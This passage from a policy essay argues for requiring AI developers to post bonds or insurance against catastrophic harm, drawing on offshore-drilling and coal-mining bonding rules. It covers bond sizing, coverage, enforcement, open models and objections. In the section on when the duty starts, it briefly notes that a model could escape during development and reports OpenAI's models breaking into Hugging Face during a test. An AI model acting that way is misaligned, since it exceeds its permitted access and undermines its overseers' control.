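Setting a bond at a percentile works fairly well for offshore platforms because the estimates at different percentiles are close together. BOEM's P70 estimate for all federal waters is only 17 percent above its P50 estimate, so choosing the wrong one causes only a small error. In the AI example, the P70 bond is $1 billion but a P71 bond would be $10 billion. The P70 bond would also be $10 billion if the chance of the smallest loss were 69 percent instead of 70, and no expert could distinguish between those two probabilities.

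The P70 bond also doesn't depend on the size of the largest possible loss. If that loss were $1 trillion instead of $100 billion, the average loss would rise to $53.2 billion, but the bond would still be $1 billion.

All these figures assume that an accident happens. It is reasonable to assume the cost will arise for a platform, which somebody will have to remove, but not for an AI model, which may never cause an accident. If the chance of an accident is 1 in 100 each year, there is a 99 percent chance that the year's loss will be zero, so even a P99 estimate of that loss would be zero.

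The next table compares four possible bonds. Its middle column assumes the developer has no money of its own. BOEM's figures imply that offshore companies rated just below investment grade pay about 4 percent of the bond amount a year, and that the average for all the bonds the 2024 rule requires would be about 8 percent.

| Size of bond | How the regulator chose it | Share of the average loss it would pay | Cost a year at 4% | Cost a year at 8% |
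|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | P70 estimate | 12% | $40 million | $80 million |
| $8.2 billion | Average loss | 39% | $328 million | $656 million |
| $20 billion | Trout's limit for commercial insurance | 51% | $800 million | $1.6 billion |
| $100 billion | Worst case | 100% | $4 billion | $8 billion |

Even a bond equal to the average loss would, on average, pay only 39 percent of that loss. In most accidents, $7.2 billion of the bond would go unused, and in the worst case the bond would be $91.8 billion too small. Although the average loss is a sensible basis for setting a premium, it is a poor guide to how much security a developer should provide.

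The costs in the lower rows are mostly theoretical, because Trout expects that insurers won't sell much more than $500 million of cover for AI catastrophes. A worst-case bond would also be out of proportion to the risk. If the chance of an accident is 1 in 100 each year, the expected harm is $82 million a year, but the bond would cost at least $4 billion.

A more practical approach would start with what the developer could pay itself. A developer that could still raise $50 billion after an accident would need no bond for the two smaller losses, and a $20 billion bond would raise compensation for victims of the largest loss from $50 billion to $70 billion. A developer with only $500 million could not fully pay for any of the three, but the same bond would cover the two smaller losses completely. A regulator could therefore ask for the largest bonds from developers whose models could do far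 more harm than those developers could pay for, up to the amount guarantors will provide.

### Design choices

#### When the duty starts and what it covers

A coal company needs a bond before it starts mining. An AI developer should need one before it trains a model or uses it internally, and the required amount could rise before release. Kierans and colleagues point out that the danger begins before release. A model could escape or be stolen during development, and companies may use their most advanced models internally for long periods before anyone else sees them. OpenAI's models, for example, broke into Hugging Face during a test.

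Lawmakers would also need a way to decide which models to cover. European law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This threshold is easy to check, but it may miss a smaller model with one very dangerous skill. Tests of what a model can do measure the risk more directly, though developers and regulators may disagree about the results.

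Trout's plan covers only a few named catastrophes. If lawmakers instead required every AI company to carry $100 million in coverage against all kinds of harm, he expects insurers would compete for the easy business, exclude the worst risks where they can, and make little effort to prevent losses. A narrow list would also leave out harms with no market price, which led to a long dispute after the *Exxon Valdez* spill over using surveys to value them. The list should still include attacks by criminals who misuse the model, or the bond would not cover some of the disasters people fear most.

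#### What counts as security, and who is excused

Oil companies on federal land can provide a surety bond or put up their own security, such as cash, a letter of credit or Treasury securities, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. These would keep their value after an AI accident, but shares in the developer or rights in its models would not, so a regulator should refuse them. A developer's captive insurer raises the same concern unless outside insurers back it. Trout adds that allowing captives would favour the largest companies, which could insure themselves and leave smaller developers without a market to buy from.

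The self-bonding test for coal companies failed partly because it relied on past accounts. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management prefers credit ratings because they also reflect a company's future cash flow. But a rating measures how likely a company is to repay its ordinary debts, and an AI developer could have an excellent rating until the day of the accident. A better test would measure what the company could pay if its AI revenue stopped. Google might pass because it has other businesses. A subsidiary should pass only if its parent has promised in writing to pay.

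#### Permission to release, and refunds

The strongest way to enforce the requirement would be to forbid the release of a covered model without proof of financial security. An official would only have to check that the guarantee was valid, which is much easier than judging whether the model is safe. Guarantors would judge safety instead, and if none would sell cover, the model could not be released. Trout thinks halting AI development just because nobody sells insurance would be a "pyrrhic victory", so he would have a mutual or a joint insurer ready to provide it.

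Enforcement is harder once a model is in use. Wyoming let Alpha keep mining without a valid bond, and a regulator might be just as reluctant to shut down a developer's main product. Barring guarantors from cancelling at short notice would help. Developers could also build up the security gradually. BOEM lets offshore companies provide theirs in three equal parts over three years, though this leaves a gap in coverage at the start.

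A developer that deposits its own money needs a way to get it back. If the model runs only on the developer's computers, the regulator could return the deposit a few years after the developer withdraws the model, once most claims have had time to appear. A bond that starts at the worst-case amount and shrinks as the developer proves its model safe would reward research, but how well it works depends heavily on how good the proof is. Weil notes that even setting the original amount would probably require better methods for estimating how much harm a model could do.

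#### Small developers and open models

Trout suggests that smaller developers might need less cover if they do less business. That makes the requirement affordable, but revenue is a poor measure of risk. The judgment-proof argument applies to a start-up with few customers and a model that could help design a biological weapon, because the firm could not pay for the harm it might cause. A small developer of a harmless model should need no bond.

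Developers of open models may earn little or nothing from each user, which leaves them no steady income to pay a premium, and they cannot withdraw the model if their cover ends. They would have to provide financial security for the whole risk before release, including the risk that somebody removes the safeguards. A developer could first offer the model only through its own service to learn how people misuse it, then publish the weights if the results were reassuring. A regulator could also require cover from companies that sell access to someone else's open model, but this requirement would not apply to people who run the model privately.

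### Objections

#### Barriers to entry

Small companies may be unable to get cover that their largest competitors do not need. The offshore rules are an example of this uneven burden. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2026) reports that BOEM's plan to relax the rules would cut the number of affected businesses from 52 to as few as 5, and that nearly all the savings would go to small businesses.

Shutting out new companies could do more damage in AI than in oil. When small drillers left the Texas oil business, larger firms took over many of their wells, and oil from one company is much like oil from another. If fewer companies develop AI models, more customers will depend on the same few, and a defect in one model will affect more of them. Basing the bond requirement on dangerous capabilities would protect most start-ups. It would still stop some companies from releasing powerful models, but a company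 that can't find anyone to guarantee payment for even part of the harm its model might do is asking strangers to bear that risk without compensation.

#### False comfort

In the sizing example, a serious accident has a 30 percent chance of costing at least $10 billion, yet a $1 billion certificate may persuade the public that the developer can pay for any accident. Kierans and colleagues make a similar point about nuclear power, where the law caps operators' liability but the damage from an accident can exceed the cap.

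A regulator could reduce the confusion by publishing its worst-case estimate next to the amount secured. Lawmakers should also avoid treating the bond amount as a cap on the developer's liability. The guarantor needs a fixed limit, but the developer can remain liable for damages above it.

#### Replacing safety rules

Trout accepts that private insurance could crowd out public regulation and leave the government without its own expertise, but he argues that insurance and regulation can also support each other. Car insurers, for example, promoted airbags and then lobbied the government to require them.

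Weil told Filan that judges sometimes read new safety rules as replacing the right to sue, and that Congress can prevent this by including a clause that preserves liability. A similar clause could require insured developers to still follow every safety rule.

A clause cannot stop politicians from using compulsory insurance as a reason not to pay for inspectors. Failing to fund inspectors would be a mistake even from the insurers' point of view, because safety rules can make a risk easier to insure, as they did with fuel tanks.
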